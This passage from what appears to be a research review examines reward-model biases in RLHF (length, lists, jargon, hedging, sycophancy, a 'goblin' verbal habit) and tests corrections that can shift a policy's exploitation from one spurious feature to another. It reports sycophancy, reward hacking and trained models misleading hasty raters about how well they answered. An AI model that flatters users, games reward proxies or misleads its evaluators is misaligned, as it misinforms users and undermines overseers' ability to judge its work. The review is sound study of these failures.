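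Two further tests changed the prompt and left the wording of the responses alone, so no rewriter could cause side effects. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer. On questions that the reward models had answered correctly without the suggestion, they scored the user's wrong answer above the right one between 24% and 63% of the time. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

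In the other test, the prompt listed the possible answers in a sentence, and the researchers moved the right answer from the start of the list to the end. Accuracy on the mathematics questions changed by 4 to 37 points, depending on the model. The DeBERTa model did better when the right answer came last, and the newer models generally did better when it came first. On MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, the newer models changed by only about 2 to 3 points. These results are strong evidence that reward models rely on something irrelevant, though the practical harm may be small because they seldom have to score answers to multiple-choice questions in ordinary use.

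### The style of a model and a turn of phrase

Fein and colleagues also report that reward models favour the style of particular language models. They took 4,800 responses by 24 language models and measured how probable each response was under each of ten language models, relative to the other nine. A response that is unusually probable under one model presumably resembles that model's own writing. They calculated the rank correlation between this relative probability and the reward.

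The correlations were mostly weak, with an average size of about 0.1 for each reward model. The largest was 0.37, between the smallest Skywork model's scores and resemblance to the writing of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled Qwen's writing. Text resembling Llama 2's writing tended to score higher with the DeBERTa model and lower with the three Skywork models.

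Fein and colleagues conclude that style contaminates the rewards, but a correlation can't establish this, because text that a capable language model assigns high probability to may also be better text. They repeated the analysis with different statistics and different sets of language models, but none of these checks controlled for the quality of the responses. Rewriting a response in another model's style without changing its content would be a stronger test, if it is possible.

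Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) report in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* that four Skywork reward models favour the "rather than" construction. The phrase is about seven times as common in their sample of language-technology papers from 2026 as in papers from 2019. The models scored sentences from these papers with and without the clause that began with the phrase. Because deleting the clause also shortens the sentence, the researchers made a third version with a clause of nearly the same length that draws no contrast. They also report that the construction is more common in the responses people and AI judges chose in public preference data.

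Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that preference training spread the phrase, but one of their own results is evidence against this. Tülu 3, an open language model, has public versions from each stage of its training. When the researchers had these versions write papers, the phrase was no more frequent after preference training than before. Recent commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, however, use it in nearly every paper they write. The researchers therefore attribute the phrase to those companies' preference data and objectives, which outsiders cannot inspect. Even if a reward model scores a phrase highly, a policy trained on preferences won't necessarily pick it up.

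### The goblins

OpenAI's post *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes a verbal habit that reached ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that two thirds of the mentions of "goblin" came from responses in the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select and which accounted for 2.5% of all responses. By these figures, an average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as an average response without that personality.

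OpenAI used a special reward in training to encourage the Nerdy style. To audit this reward, staff compared responses to the same task that did and didn't contain "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward gave higher scores to the responses containing either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets, but the post doesn't give the size of the difference.

The audit by itself shows only a correlation. The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, so using a playful metaphor was part of following them. Responses that mentioned goblins were probably also more playful in other ways, which may have raised their reward. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and rescoring the response would show whether the word itself raised the reward.

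As mentions of goblins and gremlins increased during training with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them, although the reward applied only with them. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over from one setting to the other, and that reusing the model's own responses as training examples then reinforced it. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause.

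OpenAI has since retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because OpenAI made several changes, readers can't tell from the post how much each one contributed. OpenAI also doesn't explain in the post how it built the reward or whether it used human choices to train it. If a reward model had learned from people's choices between nerdy responses, goblins could be a proxy feature like length or bold type. If OpenAI had instead prompted a language model to grade responses for nerdiness, the goblins would reflect what that model associates with nerds, and the score might not represent any human preference.

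## Whether raters value what reward models reward

In the tests described in the last section, researchers changed a feature of a response and recorded the change in score, but they rarely asked people about the same change. A reward model that adds half a point for bold type overvalues it only if raters value it less than that, so researchers also need evidence about the raters. Labels are the most obvious evidence, though a label can be interpreted in several ways.

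### What a label might stand for

Suppose someone asks how to store leftover rice. Response A advises them in two sentences to cool it quickly, refrigerate it and eat it within a day. Response B gives the same advice in its fourth paragraph, after discussing kinds of rice, the history of refrigeration and the importance of food safety. A rater with three minutes for the task picks B.

A preference label records only which response the rater clicked. She may have clicked response B without judging it to be better, because she hit the wrong button or because she saw no real difference and picked one to get to the next task.

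More probably, she did think B was better. She skimmed both responses and B looked thorough, so her click matches her evaluative judgement. With more time, though, she would have noticed that B adds nothing useful and makes the advice harder to find, and she would have picked A. Sometimes a rater also needs knowledge. If B had advised leaving the rice on the counter overnight, she would have needed to know that this can cause food poisoning. Her informed judgement is the verdict she would reach with enough time and knowledge.

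That judgement reflects her concerns, which here are keeping people from getting ill and not wasting their time. These concerns also apply to responses she has never seen. For example, they could favour a response that is longer than A because it warns against reheating rice twice. Someone who knew only that she would pick A over B on reflection might wrongly conclude that she likes short answers. A reward model that scores B above A matches her click and her judgement at the time, but not her informed judgement or her concerns.

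Developers may not want the rater's own view. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developer's judgements to new cases, in which case the developer can overrule them. They can supply evidence about a fact or a community's standards, in which case their labels can be mistaken and an informed judgement is worth more than a hasty one. Or they can have some authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public might, in which case their decision carries weight even when the developer disagrees.

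Coyne counts InstructGPT among the cases where raters extend the developer's judgements. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how often the applicants agreed with them. Yet their instructions called for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" responses without making clear whose standard to apply. Coyne suggests that such instructions lead raters to mix company policy, personal opinion and guesses about the public, which may partly explain why they disagree so often. Researchers could check this by giving two groups of raters the same pairs of responses with different instructions.

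### People and reward models on the same pairs

In June 2025, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared human judgements with reward models' choices on the same pairs of responses. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (touching on many points without explaining them). They used 100 prompts for each feature. The prompts for length, structure and jargon were short questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on language models' responses. The sycophancy prompts expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness prompts asked about research on language technology. GPT-4o wrote a response to each prompt, then used the RATE method to turn it into a pair in which one version had more of the feature than the other.

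Three people judged each pair. They could call it a tie, and they had to justify their choice in writing. For four of the features, the judges were online workers in the United States and the United Kingdom, who spent about four minutes on each task. The vagueness prompts required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the majority verdicts with the choices of four reward models trained on the same Skywork preference data.

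| Feature | Reward models chose the version with more of it | People chose the version with more of it | Reward models disagreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | about 15% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | below 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | above 50% |
| Sycophancy | somewhat below people's rate | about 50% | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | above 50% |

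Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. (The limit for length in the table follows from this average and the other figures.) The models were more likely to choose a response with more of a feature (an average correlation of +0.36 between the amount of the feature and their choices), while people were slightly less likely to choose it (−0.12).

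The disagreement rates are easier to interpret next to what chance would produce. Suppose the models choose the version with more of a feature at a rate m and people choose it at a rate h, but their choices on individual pairs are unrelated. They will then disagree in this share of cases:

m(1 − h) + (1 − m)h

For jargon this comes to 49%, and the actual figure was above 50%, so the models did no better than chance at picking out the questions where people wanted technical language. The models didn't prefer jargon, since they chose the plainer version slightly more than half the time, but they were almost indifferent to it, while people strongly disliked it.

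For structure, the models and people would disagree in about 19% of cases if their choices were unrelated, which is not far above the actual 15%. They agreed mainly because both nearly always chose the more structured version. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that the models can tell when a list helps.

The human verdicts are also uncertain. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among the three raters by counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one split as two thirds. On this measure, three raters choosing at random between two responses would average 75%, or slightly less if some chose ties. The actual averages were 72% for length, 74% for sycophancy, 77% for jargon, 81% for structure and 86% for vagueness.

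A panel of three raters often disagrees with the wider majority. If 60% of people would prefer one response, a random panel of three will pick the less popular response 35% of the time. A reward model that always matched the wider majority would then disagree with 35% of panels, so much of the measured disagreement about length and sycophancy could be noise. Noise doesn't explain the difference in overall rates for length, though, because random choices would have pulled the human figure towards 50%, and people chose the longer version only 34% of the time.

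The results for jargon and vagueness have other weaknesses. The rewriting instructions specified technically proficient readers for the jargon version and non-experts for the plain one, so online workers may have preferred the text meant for people like them. Engineers asking about their own field might choose differently. For vagueness, the people who judged the responses had designed the study and knew what it was testing.

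### Evidence that raters follow such features too

Earlier research had found some of the same tendencies in people. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2024) found that raters tended to favour responses that agreed with the user's views. In the same year, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang analysed votes on Chatbot Arena and found that length and formatting affected which response people chose. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite this analysis as evidence of bias in models, but since people cast the votes, it is more direct evidence about raters.

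The Chatbot Arena result is compatible with people's dislike of the longer versions in the 2025 experiment, because people can prefer longer responses in general and still reject padding when they see the same answer without it. A longer response on Chatbot Arena often contains more information, whereas GPT-4o had instructions to add length and change nothing else.

Jargon shows a similar contrast. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response contained jargon, the response with jargon won 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the experiment. They suggest that a feature is easier to notice when little else differs between two responses. Structured responses did better in the experiment, winning about 90% of pairs, compared with 65.5% of the training pairs that differed in structure.

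Raters can also misjudge a response because they misunderstand it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which trained language models misled people with little time or expertise into overestimating how well the models had answered questions and written programs. In a 2017 example, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's position.

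Later work attributes some sycophancy to models rather than people. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three language models as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which chose the more sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers now get many labels from such judges, so training data could contain more sycophancy than if people had labelled it. Newer judges may do better, but the reward models Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 still often scored a user's wrong suggestion above the right answer.

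### When scores contradict the labels

A reward model can also fail to reproduce the labels in its own training data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 160,800 pairs published by Anthropic. According to Coyne, Anthropic mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so these labels should reflect the raters' own judgements more than InstructGPT's labels do.

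The reward models came from OpenAssistant and were small even for their time, with 435 million parameters. Revel and colleagues compared one that had learned from Anthropic's pairs, along with other data, with an earlier version that had not. GPT-4 Turbo marked every response for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the "target" features that developers wanted to reward, and the other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and a positive tone. The researchers then fitted the equation

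score = constant for the prompt + Σ β(f) × (1 if the response has feature f, otherwise 0) + error

where β(f) estimates how much higher a response scores if it has feature f and all the other listed features are the same. For harmlessness this rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one. For eloquence it fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the pairs therefore moved the scores towards what the developers wanted, though eloquent responses still scored higher. Part of that may reflect qualities missing from the list, since an eloquent response could also be more accurate.

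The later model scored the rejected response above the chosen one in 26% of pairs, down from 43% for the earlier model. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier model matched the label and the later one did not.

GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses as equally helpful and equally harmless in 73% of pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models also agreed with the label, but on only 34% of those where both disagreed with it. So GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models tended to disagree with the same labels, although different organisations had trained them. Many of those labels may be slips or hasty judgements, or the systems may share a bias from their training text. Giving new raters plenty of time to judge these pairs would help to distinguish the two explanations.

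Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different style while preserving their meaning. The share of pairs in which the reward model matched the label fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they checked, only tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new mismatch rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. These effects are small, and people did not judge the rewritten pairs. If raters also prefer a positive tone, some would have changed their verdicts too, and the change in the reward model's scores would have reflected their preferences.

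### Distorted judgements and copied ones

A reward model can score responses badly because it distorts raters' sound judgements or because it copies unsound ones. Developers need to know which, because copying the judgements more accurately would help in the first case but make no difference, or even do harm, in the second.

Length best fits the view that reward models distort raters' judgements. In the 2025 experiment, people usually rejected the padded version and the models usually chose it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices in the experiment, so the labels don't obviously explain the models' preference. The newer reward models that score long correct solutions too low may be distorting raters' judgements in the opposite direction.

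The models' preference for jargon also looks like a distortion, but one that the training labels encourage. Responses with jargon were preferred slightly more often than they were rejected in the training data, perhaps because experts use jargon. Unlike the models, people who saw the same content in technical and plain language could separate the jargon from the expertise.

The results for structure are consistent with reward models copying human preferences, because people and models chose the structured version at almost the same rate. A list helps a rater who is skimming for four minutes, but it may not help a reader who wants to follow an argument. Testing whether people were right to prefer structure would require raters who had read the responses slowly or tried to use them.

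The reward models seem to have reproduced people's mixed reactions to sycophancy, whereas the language model judges exaggerated them. Some agreement in this experiment may have been harmless, because the prompts expressed opinions and GPT-4o had instructions not to be "over the top", but agreeing with a factual mistake is much harder to defend.

Vagueness is the hardest to classify. Specialists preferred the specific answers and the models scored the vague ones higher, which suggests distortion. But most raters are not specialists in what they judge, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may escape criticism because they are hard to prove wrong. If so, the models would be reproducing the judgements of raters who couldn't spot the problem. However, the correlation between vagueness and the label was about the same in the training data as in the specialists' choices, which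 counts against this explanation. Repeating the test with ordinary raters would be more informative.

The clearest case of a reward model copying its raters is when the raters fail to notice errors, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A reward model that predicted those raters' choices perfectly would reward the errors.

### Preferences as the wrong target

Some researchers think that even a perfect record of preferences would be the wrong target. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a preference only ranks two options. It may be a disposition to choose one, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered, but in each case the preference leaves out the reason. People construct their preferences from reasons, often using concepts such as honesty or helpfulness, which both describe and evaluate. Without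 those reasons, a model is unlikely to extend a person's choices to new cases in ways they would endorse. The rater who, on reflection, would pick the short answer about rice might want to save the reader time or might simply like short text, and a reward model needs to distinguish these reasons.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to reducing values to a single number. A rater comparing two letters to a grieving friend, one brief and restrained, the other long and warm, may think that neither is better without considering them equally good. If they were equal, correcting a typo in one would make it the better letter, but a rater who can't compare them probably still couldn't after the correction. A reward model cannot represent this, because even if it gives the letters the same score, any small improvement to one makes that letter score higher.

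They propose instead aligning a system with standards that suit its role, such as the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. A rater who decides which response follows the instructions better is applying a standard, not usually saying which response she would want for herself, so her label is evidence about what the standard requires. On this view, a reward model could be wrong to favour lists even though people chose them about 90% of the time, if the lists didn't make the answers more helpful.

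Someone still has to decide what counts as helpful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, but they too will have to rely on judgements, some of them hasty. Developers could also appeal to standards as an excuse to dismiss any verdict they dislike. Similarly, Coyne warns that a developer can claim to defer to experts or the public while keeping control of the decisions, and so appear less responsible for the results than it is.

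Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their arguments as brief and not decisive, and they accept that a single score can work in narrow settings such as mathematics homework, where people generally know how to weigh correctness against verbosity. The same is true of many of the prompts in this section. Whether to pad an answer about leftover rice doesn't raise deep conflicts of value, so an informed judgement would be a good enough target.

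They discuss informed preferences as a partial solution, because these take into account what people would learn or conclude on reflection. But some changes in people's values don't come from better information. Someone may adopt a new way of life or adapt to oppressive circumstances, and it is then unclear whether a system should follow their earlier or later preferences.

### Working out what raters believed

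Lang and Forré keep the assumption that a rater has values that a model can infer, but they allow her to be mistaken about the response in front of her. In their theory, she gives every relevant feature a weight. Then

true value = Σ (amount of the feature in the response × its weight)

feedback = Σ (amount the rater believes is there × its weight)

If a developer knew what features a rater believed a response had, the developer could use her feedback to infer how much weight she gives each feature, then apply those weights to the features the response actually has.

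One of their examples concerns computer code. Suppose that a rater's weights are −5 for security vulnerabilities, −2 for syntax errors, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity. She misses the vulnerability in a valid program and gives it 3 points, though by her own values it deserves −2. If she never notices a vulnerability in any program, her feedback is compatible with every possible weight for vulnerabilities, including a positive one, so a model could learn to reward them.

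Now suppose she notices the vulnerability in a second program with the same features and gives it −2. A developer who knows what she noticed each time can infer the weight of −5 and correct the first score. A model trained without that information has to fit scores of 3 and −2 for two equivalent programs. The best compromise is 0.5, which implies a weight of −2.5 for vulnerabilities, half the correct weight.

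The same reasoning applies to the padded answer about rice. If the rater picked it because she thought it covered more, a model should learn that she values coverage and give no credit for the extra words.

In practice, developers don't know exactly what raters believe. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute for the true account of a rater's beliefs can be good enough if it can represent everything the true account can, and if the feedback then leaves no ambiguity. They propose building one from two versions of a language model. A capable version would identify the features of a response, and the other would simulate what a rater notices. The simulated rater could be an earlier, less capable version of the model, or the same one prompted to think like a typical human evaluator. Lang and Forré call the simulation the most speculative part of their proposal. A prompt might change what a language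 model writes without changing the internal states that the method uses. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal.

The method also needs raters to notice each important kind of fault at least some of the time, which they may not do with very capable systems. It also assumes that a rater's values fit a set of fixed weights, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny.

Another problem is that different combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that even a preference for simple explanations cannot rule out that people act against their own preferences. The rater who picked the padded answer may value long text and have understood the response, or she may value coverage and have misread it. Developers could ask her what she thought the response contained. Bharadwaj and colleagues already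 required raters to explain each choice, and the explanations might show whether raters who picked padded answers thought they were getting more information.

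## What happens when a proxy is removed

Developers can try to remove a proxy feature without first working out what raters believed. If they know that a reward model overvalues length, they can subtract points from long responses, retrain the model on examples in which padded responses are ranked lower, or change how the network turns its internal state into a score. Each change can make the score depend less on length, but a policy trained on the new score may still write worse responses than before.

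### Subtracting a length penalty

A length penalty leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts the score afterwards:

corrected score = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ set to 4, a 300-token response loses 12 points and a 200-token response loses 8, so the longer response ranks higher only if its original score is more than 4 points higher. The penalty is the same for every token, so a complete list of Germany's neighbours loses as many points per token for its extra countries as a padded answer does for filler.

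Developers can also estimate the penalty from data. They fit a weighted sum of length and other features to the scores of a set of responses, then subtract the length term from those scores. Lamparth and colleagues show that refitting the corrected scores on the same set gives length a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The zero weight follows from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence that the correction worked.

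Huang and colleagues published a more flexible version in 2025, which fits a smooth curve to score against length and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues retested it on five reward models. The average size of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when responses to different prompts were pooled. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newer models ended up with negative correlations, three of them stronger than the original ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, all five correlations ended up positive, and those of the four newer models were stronger than before. For one model, the accuracy of solutions selected by best-of-n sampling fell by 3.6 points. The pooled correlation can therefore almost vanish while the score still rises or falls with length among responses to the same prompt.

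### Retraining on pairs where the feature loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data. They searched their reward models' preference data for pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected response to add the feature, and they paired this rewrite with the original chosen response, which was still labelled as the winner. They mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the data close to normal text, and trained the reward models further on the combined data.

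Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, and rewriting the rejected one with jargon raises its score by 1.5. The rewrite now leads by 0.5, so the model gives the recorded choice a probability of only 0.38. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap then has a magnitude of 0.62, compared with 0.27 for the original pair. Training therefore has the strongest effect on the gap where jargon has reversed the right order. But the two responses also differ in whatever made the chosen one better, so the model can reduce its loss without learning much about jargon. Pairs that differ in only one feature, like those Zhang and colleagues made with lists and bold type, would isolate that feature better.

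Retraining cut the average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose for structure (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and sycophancy (from 40.6% to 44.4%). Average RewardBench scores hardly changed, though Bharadwaj and colleagues call them a coarse measure of how useful the models would be in practice.

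The two increases occurred because the new labels always count the feature against a response. Before retraining, the reward models matched people's liking for structure and chose sycophantic versions slightly less often than people did, so retraining moved them further from people's choices in both cases. This makes the models worse only if people were right to prefer lists and agreement, which the experiment didn't test.

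### Deleting a direction

Fein and colleagues changed the network's internal state, a long list of numbers called activations, without changing its training. If the activations for long responses differ consistently from those for short ones, that difference is a direction in the space of possible states.

To find the direction for length, the researchers gave the reward model mathematics questions with long correct solutions and the same questions with short ones. They averaged the states in each group, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to a length of 1. Calling this direction p and the state for a new response h, the deletion is

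new state = h − (p · h) p

where p · h measures how far the state extends along p. The last layer then computes the score from the new state.

For example, suppose the state has two numbers, (2, 3), and the score is the first number plus half the second, or 3.5. If the second number encodes length and the deleted direction p is (0, 1), deletion changes the state to (2, 0) and the score to 2. But if correct solutions also tend to have a high second number, deletion removes that evidence of correctness as well. When the last layer takes a weighted sum, as it does here, deleting a direction has the same effect as changing the weights. The rest of the network still represents length, but the score no longer uses it.

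The table shows the results before and after deletion, in percentage points. The length column gives accuracy with long correct solutions minus accuracy with short ones, so a negative number means extra length lowered accuracy. The hedging column gives the average loss of accuracy when the right answer was hedged. The order column gives the difference in accuracy on mathematics questions between listing the right answer first and last. A different direction was deleted for each column.

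| Reward model | Length | Hedging | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +34.2 → +0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 37.2 → 8.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 4.4 → 2.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 7.5 → 2.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 18.2 → 16.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 24.3 → 19.1 |

Deletion almost eliminated the loss from hedging. It reduced the effect of length in most models, though the change was not statistically significant for Skywork-Llama-8B. The effect of order remained large in the AllenAI model and Skywork-Llama-8B. Deleting the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues accepted any drop smaller than 5 points, which is lenient because only about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard.

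Before the hedging proxy was deleted, Skywork-Llama-8B scored plain right answers above hedged ones on more than 98% of MMLU questions, whether or not it could identify the right answer. After deletion, it did so on 65% of the questions it could answer and 34% of those it couldn't. The model's internal state evidently already contained information about which questions it could answer, but a general penalty on hedging had masked it.

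A direction can also carry useful information. Fein and colleagues deleted the directions for the low, medium and high confidence labels. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, this raised the correlation between the label the model favoured and its success on the question from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing only half of the component along each direction left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35.

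Deletion did not solve sycophancy. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B sided with a user's wrong answer 16.0% of the time after deletion, down from 36.5%. However, on questions the model had got wrong by itself, a correct suggestion from the user helped 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. On the mathematics questions, deletion made the AllenAI model side with mistaken users more often, 88.7% of the time rather than 75.6%.

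Fein and colleagues classify length, hedging and order as "low-complexity" biases, which a single deletion can reduce, and sycophancy and model style as "high-complexity" ones. They argue that no simple deletion can remove a preference for a model's style, because it is entangled with content and varies between prompts. The classification describes which biases the method can reduce but doesn't explain why it fails on the others. For sycophancy, part of the reason may be that the researchers built the direction by comparing responses that agreed with the user to responses that disagreed, and agreement is correct whenever the user is. Deleting a direction for agreeing with mistaken users might work better, if reward models have one.

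In a test closer to actual use, Fein and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 64 responses to each prompt. Deleting the length direction raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 62.1% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval, it improved length-adjusted win rates for four of the five models when the directions were built from AlpacaEval prompts. These gains are small but encouraging, because selection favours the responses that a faulty score overrates, although reinforcement learning is a harder test.

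### Shorter answers and higher confidence

In an experiment published in May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a length penalty. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-Llama-8B in the table). They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt and learns from how each scores relative to the others. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and used four random seeds for each value, for a total of 12 runs of 600 steps each.

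As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shortened from 204 tokens to 170. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Stated confidence also became less informative. The probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

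Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple choice, did not change. TriviaQA requires the policy to write the answer, so the penalty may have affected how the policy answered questions more than its stored knowledge. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy did not change in training runs without the penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation moved from length to confidence. The reward model scores hedged answers much lower than plain ones, so it rewards a policy for sounding confident. With λ at 8, each token lowers the total reward by 0.08 points, so dropping a ten-token hedge adds 0.8 points on top of whatever the reward model adds for the plainer wording.

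A simpler explanation may be that the length penalty leads the policy to drop hedges, and perhaps useful reasoning, just because they take up space. Confidence would then rise even if the reward model ignored hedging. Repeating the experiment after deleting the reward model's hedging direction would help test this. If confidence rose just as much, the length penalty alone would probably be responsible.

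Length is also linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore make a policy more sycophantic, although the training experiment found no significant change.

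### Why an audit can miss the change

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of failure "reward bias substitution". They identify it by comparing a policy trained on the original score with one trained on the corrected score. A correction succeeds if the true reward rises and the average amount of every other spurious feature stays the same. In substitution, another spurious feature changes and the true reward doesn't rise. In overcorrection, the true reward falls but no other spurious feature changes.

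They prove that no test on the audit distribution can always distinguish these outcomes. A simplified version of their proof, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose that

score = length + confidence + quality

with each feature measured in standard deviations, and that the true reward is quality alone. The correction subtracts length. An auditor tests it on a fixed set of responses in which the three features are unrelated. Length no longer affects the score, and the correlation between the score and the true reward rises from 0.58 to 0.71. The correction seems to have worked.

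The effect of removing a proxy on a policy depends on the responses the policy wrote before training. If the features are normally distributed and the strength of the training penalty, β, is 1, training shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the score among those earlier responses. Subtracting length from the score therefore lowers each feature's average by its covariance with length. In the table, responses one standard deviation longer differ in quality by 0.3 and, in two of the cases, are less confident by 0.4.

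| Longer responses from the starting policy are | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| Worse and less confident | +0.4 | +0.3 | Success with a side effect |
| Better and less confident | +0.4 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| Better | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The auditor gets the same results in all four cases, because the responses, the scores and the correction are the same. Any other statistic calculated from this set would also be the same, even if the auditor knew the true quality of every response. A larger or more elaborate set of test responses wouldn't help if it stayed fixed while the policy varied.

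Testing on the policy-induced distribution avoids this problem because the outcomes depend only on averages over the responses behind the last three columns, which a developer can measure directly. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the original and corrected scores in best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. Developers should then compare the responses' correctness and their average length, confidence and sycophancy. This test works only for features on the developer's list, and for open-ended prompts it also requires a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's faults.

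The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It also assumes that the audit responses do not come from the starting policy. An auditor who sampled the starting policy's responses would see how length was related to confidence and quality, and could forecast the changes before training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' forecasts, described earlier, use the same relationship.

Tests that only check the ranking of responses also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking the same but has the same effect on training as halving β, so the policy moves further from its starting point. Corrections often change the scale. When Fein and colleagues deleted the hedging direction from one of the Skywork models, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 shrank from 20.2 to 5.2 points, while accuracy changed by only 0.1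 percentage points. With β unchanged, the training penalty would hold a policy back roughly four times as strongly.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases. None of the publications gave enough evidence to show that the method had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting. Five methods lowered the true reward in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence came from the reviewers' own retests. One of the two was the deletion method, which Fein and Lamparth had developed and which still improved results for four of the five reward models.

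Another 12 publications reported that a trained or selected policy's responses had improved, but didn't report changes in a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 didn't measure whether the policy's responses improved. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, although a length penalty is likely to affect it. These gaps don't show that the corrections failed, and some of the 12 may have succeeded completely.

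The direct evidence for substitution also comes from only one small policy, one reward model and one training algorithm. Lamparth and colleagues had to decide in advance which features to track, so their method can rule out substitution only among those features. They also compare averages, which can miss a change that makes some responses overconfident and others too hesitant.

### What substitution says about the reward model

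If developers stop a reward model from using length, a policy can exploit confidence instead, and if they block that too, it can exploit another feature. A reward model that scored only non-evaluative features would certainly allow this substitution, but substitution does not necessarily mean that a model fails to represent quality.

But a model with a good measure of quality would do the same. The score in the example above includes quality. If it were only length plus confidence, subtracting length would change the averages by the same amounts, because those changes depend only on the part of the score that the correction removes. Confidence would rise by 0.4 even if the score gave it no weight. A rise in confidence after a length penalty is therefore weak evidence about what else the reward model scores, let alone what it represents.

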